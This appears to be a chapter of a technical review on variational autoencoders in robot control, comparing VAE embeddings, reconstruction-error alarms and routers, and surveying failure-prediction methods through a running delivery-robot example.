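A policy that takes all 12,288 values of a camera frame as input can fit its training drives by relying on coincidences, such as a floor stain where the expert happened to turn. An embedding of 30 numbers probably leaves out the stain, so the policy can't learn to rely on it.

An embedding may also be disentangled, meaning that each latent variable corresponds to one factor behind the image, such as the robot's angle to the wall or the colour of the lamps. A policy that steers by the angle variable and ignores the lamp variable should keep working when someone installs orange lamps.

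But the VAE learns to compress frames without any information about driving. The thin cable on the corridor floor hardly affects the reconstruction loss, so the embedding may omit it. If it does, frames with and without the cable have almost the same embedding, and a policy with a frozen encoder can't learn to stop for the cable, even from many demonstrations of the expert doing so.

Distances between embeddings can also mislead a policy. In *Accounting for the Sequential Nature of States to Learn Features*, Michlo, Jarvis and colleagues (2022) found that these distances tend to follow pixel differences. In their grid world, the agent is an 8-by-8-pixel square that moves 8 pixels at a time, so two frames differ in 128 pixels whether the agent has moved to the next cell or to the opposite corner. If it moved one pixel at a time, its positions in neighbouring frames would overlap, and the frames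 would differ in only 16 pixels. Without this overlap, the VAEs they tested failed to learn useful features. Adding a loss term that pulled together the embeddings of frames close in time fixed much of the problem, and an agent trained on the frozen embeddings earned more reward.

Another remedy is to fine-tune the encoder along with the policy, so that the policy's errors can train the encoder to represent the cable. However, the decoder was trained on the old codes. Unless the engineer retrains it too, it will reconstruct familiar frames less accurately, and the robot will no longer be able to rely on reconstruction error to detect unfamiliar ones.

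### DARLA and World Models

The central claim of *DARLA* (2017) was that disentangled embeddings make reinforcement learning policies more robust. The method first trains a β-VAE, usually with β above 1, and then trains a policy on the resulting features. The aim was zero-shot transfer, where the policy works in a changed environment without further training.

Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) divides an agent into three networks: a VAE that compresses each frame into a code, a recurrent network that predicts the next code, and a small controller that chooses the action. Only the controller uses the reward. For a simulated car race, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018) lists about 4.3 million parameters for the VAE and 867 for the controller. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), this controller was the first to solve the race,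 which requires an average score of 900 over 100 attempts. A controller trained entirely on the recurrent network's predictions of a second game also worked in the real game.

The controller's score in the race shows that a very small policy can be enough once other networks have compressed the images. The controller also received the recurrent network's state, so the score doesn't show how well a policy would do with the VAE's code alone.

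### 240 encoders and 11,520 policies

Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) tested DARLA's claim on a much larger scale in *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*. Their robot is a finger with three joints above a bowl-shaped stage, and it must either reach a cube or push the cube to a target.

Träuble and colleagues trained 240 VAEs on simulated images, each with ten latent variables. The VAEs differed in β (1, 2 or 4), in whether training added noise to the images, and in their random seeds. Half used a form of weak supervision that encourages disentanglement. The researchers then froze the encoders and trained 11,520 policies in simulation. Each policy received the embedding and the finger's joint angles and velocities, so it needed the camera mainly to find the cube.

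The VAEs' training images included cubes in eight colours, but the policies trained with only four of them. Testing with the other four colours therefore takes only the policy outside its training data, while testing with entirely new colours takes the encoder outside its training data as well. Further tests replaced the cube with a sphere or moved the policy to a real robot.

The policies worked well with the sphere, although the encoders had not been trained on one. When the sphere had a colour used in policy training, every policy brought the finger within 5 centimetres of it on average. More than 98.5% of policies did so with colours used only in encoder training, and almost 70% did so with entirely new colours.

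The table shows which properties of a VAE predicted how well its policies would reach for the object in simulation.

| Property of the VAE | Colours new to the policy only | Colours new to the encoder too |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ELBO and reconstruction loss | Predictive | Not predictive |
| How well a small network can read the scene from the code, on familiar images | Predictive | Much weaker |
| The same measure, on shifted images | Predictive | Strongly predictive |
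| Disentanglement | Weakly predictive at first | Not predictive |

The weak link with disentanglement disappeared when Träuble and colleagues compared VAEs whose codes were equally informative about the scene. By contrast, *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (2020), an earlier study of the same setup, found disentanglement a good predictor of performance on unfamiliar images, though its tasks were much simpler, such as reading the cube's position from the code.

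A small calculation suggests why separation may matter less than information. Suppose the robot should turn 10 degrees for each unit of wall angle $a$, whatever the lamp colour $c$. If the code is $(a, c)$, the policy needs weights of 10 and 0. If the code is the mixture $(a + c,\ a - c)$, weights of 5 and 5 give

$$5(a + c) + 5(a - c) = 10a.$$

With suitable weights, the lamp colour cancels out, and the policy can learn those weights from drives in which both factors vary. If the cable is missing from the code, no weights can recover it. Träuble and colleagues also tried a penalty that encourages a policy to use few latent variables, which ought to favour disentangled codes. The penalty improved generalisation overall, but no more for disentangled codes than for others.

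To test transfer to a real robot, they first ran 960 policies with a red cube, and many scored well without any real-world training. They then picked 50 policies whose encoders had done best on the third measure in the table, using real images, and tested them with green and blue cubes. About 80% placed the finger within 5 centimetres of the cube. This isn't the success rate of an average policy, because the selection used labelled photographs of the real robot. For pushing, they show individual successes but no success rate. Encoders trained with noisy images transferred better.

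The third measure also takes little computation, since learning to reach took about 1,000 times as much as training the small network. The delivery robot's engineer could label a few hundred frames with the distance to the wall, train a small network to predict that distance from the embeddings of frames taken under white lamps, and test it on frames taken under orange ones. If its typical error rises from 5 centimetres to 40, a policy that uses the same embedding will probably steer badly too. A separate test should check whether a network can use the embedding to detect a cable on the floor.

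### Better reconstructions, worse policies

If the reconstruction loss doesn't predict how well a policy performs on new inputs, an engineer shouldn't choose an encoder by that loss alone. Several results from 2025 and 2026 support this, though the evidence is mixed.

In *La-JEPA*, Clémente, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy on two kinds of features. One came from V-JEPA 2.1, a video network that learns by predicting the features of hidden parts of a video, without reconstructing pixels. The other came from the VAE of Wan2.2, a large video generator. The table gives success rates for their smallest policy on two sets of simulated tasks, each with a more heavily altered version.

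| Test | V-JEPA features | VAE latents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LIBERO | 97.9% | 96.5% |
| LIBERO-Plus (altered) | 79.5% | 68.9% |
| RoboTwin, clean scenes | 85.6% | 71.9% |
| RoboTwin, randomised scenes | 33.1% | 4.7% |

In both cases, the VAE falls much further behind when the scenes differ from the training data. Clémente and colleagues suggest that video VAEs use much of their capacity for pixel accuracy, which isn't necessary for control. The policy also learned to predict future features in the same space as its input, so the comparison changes a training target as well as the input.

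The better encoder was frozen except for a small trainable correction to its weights. Removing that correction lowered the LIBERO-Plus score by 4.7 points, and removing random alterations to the training images lowered it by 13.0. Some of the robustness attributed to an embedding may therefore come from how the policy was trained.

However, a small VAE trained on the robot's own images can do well. In *Geometry-Aware Policy Imitation* (Li, Darwiche and colleagues, 2025), the robot finds the demonstrations closest to its current situation, judged partly by the distance between image embeddings, and follows their movements. On a task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, a VAE trained only to reconstruct images scored 88, compared with 87 for an encoder trained to find the block's position and 84 for features from a pretrained image network. The VAE took about 0.3 hours to train. This is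 close to the best case for a VAE, because the scene contains little apart from the block, and the block is large enough to noticeably affect the reconstruction loss.

The reconstruction loss can also be useful while a network trains. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) found that a policy improved less when the world model it practised in had been trained without a decoder. The paper also notes that another world model planned better without a decoder, and suggests that planning benefits from a compact code, while learning a policy needs more detail about the objects.

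Even then, a lower loss may not be better. Hasan, Biedenkapp and Awad, in *PLASDecoupledCVAE* (2026), used a conditional VAE that encodes actions instead of images. The policy chooses a code, and the decoder turns it into a movement, which keeps the policy close to actions in the data. On a reaching task, the VAE with the lowest loss (0.0023) led to an average reward of −23.9, while one with a loss of 0.0058 led to a better average of −19.1. They trained only one policy per setting, so chance in training could account for some of the difference.

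*LatentQuant* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compressed a video VAE to 4-bit numbers while leaving the policy that uses its codes unchanged. The table shows a standard video-quality score for the reconstructions and the policy's success on LIBERO.

| Version of the VAE | Reconstruction score | Policy success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.7409 | 95.5% |
| Compressed, no retraining | 0.7266 | 94.4% |
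| Compressed, encoder and decoder retrained together | 0.7403 | 10.5% |
| Compressed, encoder matched to the original and then frozen | 0.7340 | 95.75% |

Retraining both the encoder and the decoder nearly restored the reconstructions but ruined the policy, because the reconstruction loss doesn't constrain what a code means. If the encoder flips the sign of every latent variable and the decoder flips it back, the output images stay the same, but a policy that turned right for positive values now turns left. Real drift is less regular than a sign change, but it has the same effect on a policy that can't adapt.

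The delivery robot's engineer faces this risk whenever the VAE trains on new frames, for example after a footbridge is added. The risk may be smaller at full numerical precision. Deng and colleagues measured a relative change in the codes of 0.084 at full precision and 0.714 at 4 bits after the same amount of training. The engineer should still retest the policy after any change to the encoder, even if reconstructions improve.

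### New combinations

An embedding is most useful when it describes scenes missing from the training data. Ten factors with five possible values each give nearly 10 million combinations of a robot's surroundings, but a dataset needs to cover only the 50 individual values if the encoder can combine them. However, a detector based on the same VAE can flag an unfamiliar scene only if the VAE models it badly.

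*Linearly Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representations and their Out-of-Distribution Behaviour* (Tonnaer, 2023) makes this conflict explicit. Tonnaer left certain combinations of factors out of the training images, then tested whether each VAE's ELBO could distinguish them from the familiar ones. In these tests, an AUROC of 0.5 is the ideal result and 1 is the worst, because "bad OOD detection indicates good generalisation."

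In a dataset of arrows that vary in direction and colour, Tonnaer removed blocks of combinations from the training data in seven sizes, labelled 0.125 to 0.875. The VAEs generalised decently up to a block size of 0.375 and got worse beyond it. On two datasets of simple objects, they usually handled a small gap in the combinations, but with a larger gap they tended to get one factor right and the other wrong. For example, when squares had never appeared on one side of the image in training, the VAEs reconstructed squares there in the right position but with the wrong shape. They reconstructed values entirely outside the training range badly. VAEs designed for disentanglement did not consistently beat an ordinary one, which agrees with *The role of disentanglement in generalisation*, whose tests Tonnaer repeated.

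Encoders often generalised further than decoders. Tonnaer examined how one VAE, trained with information about how the factors change, encoded the missing arrows. Up to a block size of 0.5, the codes kept most of the right structure even though the ELBO was poor. With larger blocks, the codes for missing arrows began to overlap with those for familiar ones. In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) also try to separate encoder errors from decoder errors, since a bad reconstruction alone could come from either.

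Suppose the delivery robot's VAE has seen white lamps everywhere and orange lamps only in the car park, and someone then fits orange lamps in the corridor. At least three outcomes are possible:

| Encoder | Decoder | Alarm | Embedding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codes an orange corridor | Draws an orange corridor | Silent | Correct |
| Codes an orange corridor | Draws it too dark | May sound | Correct |
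| Codes a white corridor or an orange car park | Draws that familiar scene clearly | Probably sounds | Wrong |

In the middle row, the alarm may stop a policy that had all the information it needed. The alarm is most valuable in the last row, because the policy receives an ordinary-looking code for the wrong scene. Tonnaer found cases like both of these among the arrows. One VAE reconstructed missing arrows as dark, uneven images with roughly the right direction and colour. Another produced clearer arrows in a familiar but incorrect combination, and these had the higher pixel error.

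The policy isn't necessarily safe when the VAE generalises and raises no alarm. During training, orange light appeared only in the car park, so the policy may have learned to drive faster whenever the lamp variable is high. It would then speed up in the corridor, even though the embedding is correct.

### Embedding, alarm and router compared

The table compares the three uses in their simplest forms. "Alarm" means a threshold on one VAE's loss, with a policy that takes raw frames as input.

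| | Embedding | Alarm | Router |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data needed | Frames and driving data from every setting, preferably together | The policy's training frames, plus held-out drives for the threshold | Separate frames and driving data for each setting |
| Small shift | May keep driving correctly | May stop needlessly | May choose the wrong sub-policy |
| Large shift | Acts without warning | Stops if the loss is high | Stops only if it also has thresholds |
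| Adding a setting | Risks forgetting the old ones | Needs a retrained VAE and a new threshold | Leaves the old parts unchanged |
| Work per frame, besides the policy | One encoder | One encoder and decoder | Every autoencoder |
| How failure shows | Bad driving | Needless stops, or bad driving after a missed alarm | A wrong choice in the log, then bad driving |

The embedding is most attractive at the boundaries between the robot's three settings. If the training drives include the edge of the lawn, one policy can learn the whole crossing, so control doesn't switch abruptly between sub-policies. The embedding also suits mild changes within a setting, such as new lamps or fallen leaves, as long as the encoder still represents the path correctly. But at the top of a staircase, the encoder might produce a code similar to that of an open car park, and the robot would keep driving.

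The router has the advantage when settings arrive one at a time. A single policy that trains only on a new footbridge is likely to forget the corridor, as the single policy did in Erden and colleagues' games. The engineer can prevent this by keeping the data from the old drives and retraining on old and new data together.

A new encoder also produces embeddings that don't match those saved from old drives. *Continual Robot Policy Learning via Variational Neural Dynamics* (2026) deals with a similar problem by re-encoding all stored data after each update, then freezing the encoder while the policy trains. For the delivery robot, this means storing the frames themselves, which take about 440 megabytes per hour of driving uncompressed, compared with about 4 megabytes for the embeddings.

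None of the three can detect waterlogged grass that looks normal, and all three may miss the cable. But the alarm and the router can be paired with policies that take raw frames as input, and those policies might steer around the cable.

No published study seems to compare all three on the same robot under the same changes. The closest studies compare two at a time and don't include VAE embeddings. In Aljundi and colleagues' video test, one network trained on all settings together did almost as well as the gated experts, which suggests that a single policy may lose little when all the data are available at once. Erden and colleagues found a large advantage for separate policies, but their single policy learned the tasks in sequence. The choice between an embedding and a router may therefore depend less on the VAE than on whether the engineer can keep the old data.

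### Acting on the embedding, rejecting on the loss

One VAE can both supply the policy's input and detect unfamiliar frames. The encoder runs once per frame, the policy takes the latent means as input, and the decoder reconstructs the frame from the same means. If the reconstruction error is too high, the fallback takes over. Amini and colleagues' driving network, in which one latent variable is the steering command, is an early version of this design.

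*Dreaming the Unseen* (2026) describes a newer version without a VAE. Its encoder turns a 3D scan of the scene and the robot's own position into a latent code, which feeds both a policy and a world model. When the robot detects an unfamiliar input, it halts and locates the object it was handling. The world model then predicts the next codes, and the policy acts on those predictions instead of the corrupted observations until the robot recovers. This keeps the robot working through a disturbance, but only while the predictions stay accurate.

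On the delivery robot, the alarm adds roughly the computation needed to run the decoder. If that is too much, the decoder can run on every third frame. This would delay an alarm by at most two frames, or 0.2 seconds, during which a robot moving at 1.5 metres a second travels 30 centimetres.

Choosing the threshold is harder than it would be with one VAE per setting. Suppose ordinary frames have errors of about 0.012 in the corridor and 0.040 on the lawn. A shared threshold of 0.060 suits the lawn, but a corridor frame could then have five times its usual error without triggering an alarm. The program can instead use the embedding to find the familiar frames that the current one resembles, and compare its error with theirs, as *ARES* does. If the encoder places a strange corridor near the lawn frames, though, the comparison will be too lenient.

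The alarm must also account for differences between the VAE's training data and the policy's. In Träuble and colleagues' study, the VAEs had trained on eight colours and the policies on only four of them, so the other four would not have raised the VAE's loss much. Most of the policies still worked with those colours, but a driving policy might not. If the delivery robot's VAE trained on frames from the whole campus and its policy on only three routes, a low loss means only that the frame resembles something on the campus. A second check can compare the frame's embedding with those from the policy's training drives. The pixel error then detects frames that the encoder represents wrongly, and the latent distance detects frames that it represents correctly but that the policy never trained on.

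An alternative is to use a broad pretrained encoder for the policy's input and a separate small VAE, trained only on the policy's own drives, to detect unfamiliar inputs. This eases the conflict in Tonnaer's experiments, because the encoder can generalise as widely as possible while the VAE stays narrow. Engineers can also fine-tune the encoder without affecting detection, as long as the VAE reconstructs the camera frames and not the encoder's features. However, the robot must run a second encoder on every frame. The narrow VAE will also stop the robot more often in places the policy could have handled, so this design works best with a fallback that keeps the robot moving.

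## When unfamiliarity and policy failure differ

A VAE alarm measures whether a frame resembles the training data, but the delivery robot's engineer wants to know whether the policy is about to make a mistake. Either can happen without the other, which gives four cases:

| | Policy copes | Policy fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Familiar frame** | An ordinary stretch of corridor | A narrow doorway from the training drives, where the policy still clips the doorpost |
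| **Unfamiliar frame** | The same corridor with its ceiling painted black | The top of a staircase |

A perfect novelty detector flags every case in the bottom row and none in the top row. It therefore stops the robot because of the black ceiling but does not prevent it from hitting the doorpost.

Suppose the robot meets 1,000 situations, of which 910 are familiar and 90 are unfamiliar, and it mishandles 10 of each kind. A perfect novelty detector raises 90 alarms, 80 of them unnecessary, and catches 10 of the 20 failures. If it outputs only yes or no, its AUROC is 1 for unfamiliar situations but 0.71 for failures. A better VAE or threshold can't help, because the detector already separates familiar from unfamiliar situations perfectly.

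Improving a policy can make an unfamiliarity detector's alarms less useful for predicting failure. If a new policy handles 89 of 90 unfamiliar situations, the detector still raises 90 alarms, but only one corresponds to a failure. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* argues that, for policies trained on large and varied robot datasets, a shift in observations is not, by itself, a reliable sign that the policy will fail.

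### Ignoring harmless novelty

The black ceiling comes from McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty*. They use a VAE to translate unfamiliar frames into familiar ones, then check whether the translation leaves any doubt about a collision. InFeR's action-trained latent space has a similar aim, since it leaves out details that don't affect steering. For each frame, their program does the following:

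1. The encoder turns the frame into a latent distribution.
2. The program draws several codes and decodes each into an image, which tends to look like a familiar scene.
3. A separate network takes each image and the planned steering commands, and predicts the time to a collision.
4. The robot asks for help if $\mu - \beta\sigma < 2$ seconds, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the predictions. Here $\beta$ sets how cautious the robot is.

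With a black ceiling, the decoded images might differ in colour but show the same walls. If the predictions average 4 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.3, and $\beta$ is 2, the mean minus $\beta$ standard deviations is 3.4 and the robot drives on. With an unfamiliar obstacle, some images might show a box and others bare floor. If the mean is still 4 seconds but the standard deviation rises to 1.5, the result is 1.0 and the robot asks for help.

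McAllister and colleagues trained the networks on recordings of a small remote-control car in one building and tested them on 29,138 short motions from another building. They assumed that human help always prevents a crash. The table shows the share of crashes prevented when the car drives itself 50% or 90% of the time.

| Basis for asking for help | 50% autonomous | 90% autonomous |
| --- | --- | --- |
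| VAE likelihood alone | 23.6% | 7.6% |
| One collision predictor | 85.3% | 50.7% |
| One predictor plus VAE likelihood | 81.3% | 7.6% |
| One predictor on VAE translations | 87.5% | 50.8% |
| Ensemble of predictors | 89.6% | 65.2% |
| Ensemble on VAE translations | 91.4% | 64.0% |

Asking for help at random half the time would avert about half the crashes, so the VAE likelihood did worse than chance. One possible reason is that a car about to hit a wall has mostly plain wall in view, which a VAE can reconstruct easily. The whole test building was also new, so the score could only rank unfamiliar frames against each other, and that ranking is a weak guide to danger.

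Most of the improvement comes from predicting collisions directly. Translating the frames adds about 2 points at 50% autonomy but slightly worsens the ensemble's results at 90%.

Translation can also remove a hazard from the image. The method assumes that new scenes have the same underlying factors as the old ones, such as the positions of obstacles. In simulation, the uncertainty rose when unfamiliar traffic cones appeared. But if a VAE replaced a thin cable with bare floor in every sample, the collision predictor would receive identical, safe-looking corridors. McAllister and colleagues offer no guarantee against such errors.

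### Failures on ordinary-looking frames

A policy can also fail by keeping its skills in a new situation but pursuing the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied this kind of failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. One of their tests used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it to random places, the policy still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

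Throughout training, "move right" earned the same reward as "reach the coin", and it was apparently easier to learn. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the policy to handle coins placed anywhere.

The delivery robot could fail the same way. If every recorded delivery ended at the last door of the corridor, the policy may have learned to drive there no matter who the parcel is for.

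Langosco and colleagues class these failures as out-of-distribution because the coin's position has changed. A perfect novelty detector could therefore catch them, but a VAE that scores single frames would probably miss them, because the scenery, enemies and coin are of familiar kinds and the coin covers few pixels. This is an inference, since nobody seems to have published a test of it with a VAE.

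The closest test is by Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. Their policy could ask for help from a second policy that had trained with randomly placed coins. They tried two kinds of trigger over 1,000 levels:

- **Uncertainty about the action.** The policy mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall, after it had already passed the coin.
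- **Unfamiliar observations.** These triggers used Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map familiar inputs close to a single point and scores new inputs by their distance from it. On raw frames, it barely beat the uncertainty triggers. On the policy's own internal features it did better, but only about as well as asking for help at random moments.

Trinh and colleagues then trained two triggers on the test levels, which an engineer usually couldn't do, to find out what information was available. The trigger given raw frames requested help in 11.4% of steps with the coin in view and in no steps without it. The trigger given the policy's features requested help in 6.1% of steps with the coin in view and 13.4% without it, because it had learned to request help near ledges, where the coin often was. The policy's features apparently didn't represent the coin, so no detector built on them could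 react to it.

An attacker can also craft inputs that keep the reconstruction error low while the policy mishandles them.

### Labels based on what happens next

An engineer with a good simulator can label each camera frame by its consequences instead of its novelty. *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal, 2023) does this for a simulated aircraft taxiing at 5 metres a second. As in Sinha and colleagues' taxiing test, a network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images. A simple controller then steers the aircraft back towards the centre line.

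They call a state unsafe if the aircraft, starting there and following this controller, leaves the runway within 8 seconds. The set of all such states is the backward reachable tube. To find it, they compute

$$V(x) = \min_{\tau}\, l(x_\tau),$$

where $x_\tau$ is the aircraft's state $\tau$ seconds after starting from $x$, and $l$ is its distance from the edge of the runway, which is negative once it has left. If the aircraft comes no closer than 2 metres to the edge, $V$ is 2 and the starting state is safe. If it overshoots the edge by 1 metre, $V$ is −1 and the starting state is unsafe, even if the aircraft was on the centre line at the time.

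Working backwards is faster than simulating a separate run from every starting state because the program can reuse results from neighbouring states. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) replaced the grid of states with a neural network in a longer version of the work, *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*. They estimate that a million separate runs would take about 70 days, compared with about 15 hours for their method.

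Gupta and colleagues compared these labels with simpler ones that mark a frame as a failure when the error in the network's estimate of the aircraft's position and heading exceeds a threshold. The two kinds of label disagreed for some states because the aircraft stayed on the runway despite a poor estimate, and for others because an error below the threshold grew until the aircraft left the runway. Changing the threshold didn't remove the disagreement.

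This casts doubt on reconstruction error as a predictor of policy failure, since it is even less directly related to the outcome. The autoencoder can reconstruct a frame well and the policy's network can still estimate the position incorrectly.

The longer study gives examples in which the appearance of the images did not predict whether the aircraft would taxi safely. Overcast skies changed the images noticeably but hardly changed which states were unsafe, because the program averages and shrinks each image before the network receives it. On one runway in clear morning light, the network confused a side marking with the centre line and steered the aircraft off the runway. At night the marking was too dim to cause this error, and the aircraft taxied safely from the same starting point.

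Gupta and colleagues used the labels to train an ordinary image classifier on 240,000 frames from three runways, in the morning and at night. They tested it in the late afternoon on those runways and two new ones. It caught 90% to 97% of the unsafe frames and classified 90% to 98% of all frames correctly. When the classifier flagged a frame, the aircraft slowed slightly and kept slowing until frames were classified as safe again. On one runway, this cut the share of unsafe starting states from 25.75% to 18.24%. That improvement is modest for such an accurate detector, which suggests that the fallback of slowing the aircraft was the weaker part.

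The classifier has weaknesses too. It did badly on a runway with yellow lines, which its training runways lacked. When Chakraborty and colleagues used a stricter conformal threshold, meant to catch 99.5% of unsafe frames, the share of frames classified correctly at one new airport fell from about 83% to 71% because the classifier rejected many safe frames. The conformal guarantee didn't apply there, since frames from a new airport aren't exchangeable with the calibration frames.

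A VAE could fill part of this gap by flagging frames unlike those the classifier was trained on. The delivery robot's engineer would also need a realistic campus simulation to produce the classifier's training labels, whereas a VAE needs only recorded frames.

### Detecting a change and preventing an accident

In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) tested whether methods that detect changes also give enough warning to prevent accidents. Their simulated robot arm had to pick up a box and move it to a target, which it did in 99 of 100 attempts under normal conditions. They made five changes to the task and ran 100 attempts with each. They counted an accident when the box fell to the floor or dropped onto the table from more than 10 centimetres.

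One of their three detectors measured the distance to the nearest training state, another predicted several steps ahead with a recurrent network, and the third was PEDM, the ensemble of dynamics models that Prashant and colleagues later compared with COTD. None of the three was a VAE. The table shows results for PEDM, which had the best average rate of timely alarms.

| Change | Successful attempts | Attempts with an accident | AUROC for detecting the change | Accidents flagged in time |
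| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 14 | 52 | 0.99 | 98% |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 82 | 30 | 0.78 | 43% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 56 | 36 | 0.98 | 81% |
| Box near the edge of the table | 89 | 12 | 0.77 | 75% |
| Moving box | 44 | 68 | 0.98 | 29% |

To find out how early an alarm had to come, Haider and colleagues replayed each accident, stopping the arm one step earlier each time until the accident no longer happened. The alarm had to come 10 to 20 steps before the accident on average, depending on the change. With the moving box, stopping the arm could prevent only 27 of the 68 accidents, however early the alarm came, which limits how useful even a detector with an AUROC of 0.98 can be.

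All three detectors had an average AUROC of about 0.9 for detecting the changes. However, they gave timely warnings of only 52% to 65% of accidents and raised alarms in 81% to 85% of the cases that didn't need one. In many of those false alarms, the box really was larger or in an unusual place, but the arm could cope with the change. Haider and colleagues conclude that unfamiliarity is a sensitive but unspecific sign of danger.

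The detectors never controlled the arm during these tests, so the results show which accidents a timely stop could have prevented, but not how much safer the complete system would be. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that false alarms can also train operators to ignore real ones.

### Predicting failure from successful runs

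Collecting examples of failure on a real robot is expensive and sometimes dangerous, so several recent methods train only on successful runs and treat a run that departs from them as a likely failure. Under these methods, a view of a dropped parcel counts as unfamiliar even if it is common in the robot's recordings, because it is rare in the successful ones.

In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) present FAIL-Detect, which reduces each moment of a run to one score and compares it with a conformal threshold that varies over time. They compared nine scores on robot arms trained by imitation, in four simulated tasks and two real ones (folding a towel and cleaning up a spill). In some tests they changed the conditions, for example by bumping the camera or crumpling the towel.

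Their own score, logpZO, uses a flow that turns observations from successful runs into Gaussian noise. If a new observation turns into numbers that are too large for such noise, the score is high. The main competitors were:

- **Random network distillation (RND).** One network learns to imitate the outputs of another, fixed network with random weights. It trains only on data from successful runs, so its imitation tends to be poor on anything else.
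- **STAC.** The policy generates 256 possible plans at each step, and the score measures how much they differ from the previous step's plans for the same moments.
- **PCA-kmeans.** The score is the distance from the current image features to the nearest of 64 cluster centres in the training data.

Xu and colleagues judged each score by two measures of accuracy in each test condition, which gave 16 comparisons in simulation and 12 on the real robot.

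| Score | Top three in simulation (of 16) | Best in simulation | Top three on the real robot (of 12) | Best on the real robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| logpZO | 11 | 9 or 10 (the paper gives both) | 9 | 7 |
| RND | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| STAC | 9 | 4 | Too slow to test | Too slow to test |
| PCA-kmeans | 3 | 0 | 7 | 1 |

STAC took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with about 0.04 for logpZO, and it usually raised the alarm after a successful run would have finished.

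The best score in each condition had an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing gives 50%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because an engineer has to choose one score in advance.

None of the nine scores was a VAE's reconstruction error, although Xu and colleagues cite earlier work that used it to monitor a mobile robot with an arm. The delivery robot's engineer therefore can't learn from this comparison how a VAE would rank. But logpZO's good results show that scores based on observations alone can be useful when successful runs define what counts as familiar.

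Harmless novelty remained a problem. Most scores did worse when the real robot started from a changed scene and their thresholds had been calibrated only under ordinary conditions. Some flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. Calibrating on successful runs from the changed scene helped, but that requires knowing about the change beforehand. Xu and colleagues suggest that some of the alarms on successful runs were reasonable, because those runs were often slow or jerky.

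Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, try to reduce such alarms with a method called FIPER. It applies RND to the policy's internal features and also measures how uncertain the policy is about its next actions. It raises an alarm only if both scores, added up over a short period, exceed their thresholds.

FIPER measures uncertainty by entropy instead of variance because a good policy may have several acceptable options. Suppose the delivery robot's policy generates eight possible steering angles in front of a post, four at 20 degrees left and four at 20 degrees right. The standard deviation is 20 degrees, but the entropy is only $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats because there are two distinct options. A policy that instead spreads the eight angles evenly from 17.5 degrees left to 17.5 degrees right is more likely to hit the post. Its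 standard deviation is lower, at 11.5 degrees, but its entropy is higher, at $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$ nats when the angles are sorted into 5-degree bins.

Across five simulated and real environments, FIPER predicted failures more accurately and earlier than existing methods. Because it requires both scores to be high, it can't raise more false alarms than either score would alone, but it can miss more failures. It raises no alarm if the policy clips a familiar doorpost, because the observation score is low, or if the policy drives confidently towards a staircase, because the action score is low.

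*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* detects failures by comparing several trained copies of the policy, without requiring the input to be unfamiliar. Each copy produces an action by starting from random numbers and adjusting them in small steps. The score measures how much the direction of those steps differs between copies. Its overall accuracy at detecting failures was 8 percentage points higher than that of existing methods.

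Disagreement among the networks in an ensemble can reveal a failure on a familiar frame, which a VAE alarm would miss, but only if the networks make different mistakes. In the taxiing study, Gupta and colleagues also tried an ensemble of five networks. In some unsafe states, all five confidently gave similar wrong estimates, and in some safe states they disagreed.

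## Testing detectors and routers with the policy running

As Haider and colleagues' test with the moving box showed, a detector can recognise a change almost perfectly and still warn too late. To find out whether an alarm makes the delivery robot safer, an engineer has to run the policy and measure how the deliveries turn out as well as how well the scores separate. One workable procedure is:

1. Divide the recordings by whole drives into sets for training the VAE, setting the threshold and testing.
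2. Choose changes of all three kinds (new-looking observations, rarely visited states and changed dynamics), each at several strengths. Include some that the policy can handle.
3. Fix the score, smoothing, threshold and fallback before any test.
4. Run each scenario from the same starting point with the alarm switched off and then on, and run a copy without the change.
5. Record alarms and their timing, along with collisions, completed deliveries and needless stops.
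6. Repeat the whole process with newly trained networks.

The last step matters because drives that use the same policy and VAE share the quirks of one training run. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up to OOD-RL-Bench by the same researchers, uses ten separately trained policies in each environment and counts each policy, not each episode, as one observation.

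### Choosing the strength of a change

The strength of a blur and the slipperiness of a floor have no common unit. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) therefore grade noise by how much it reduces the agent's total reward. Their light, medium and strong levels reduce it by about 1%, 25% and 50%, even for an agent trained with the noise. The delivery robot's engineer could similarly grade dim lamps and wet grass by how many deliveries fail.

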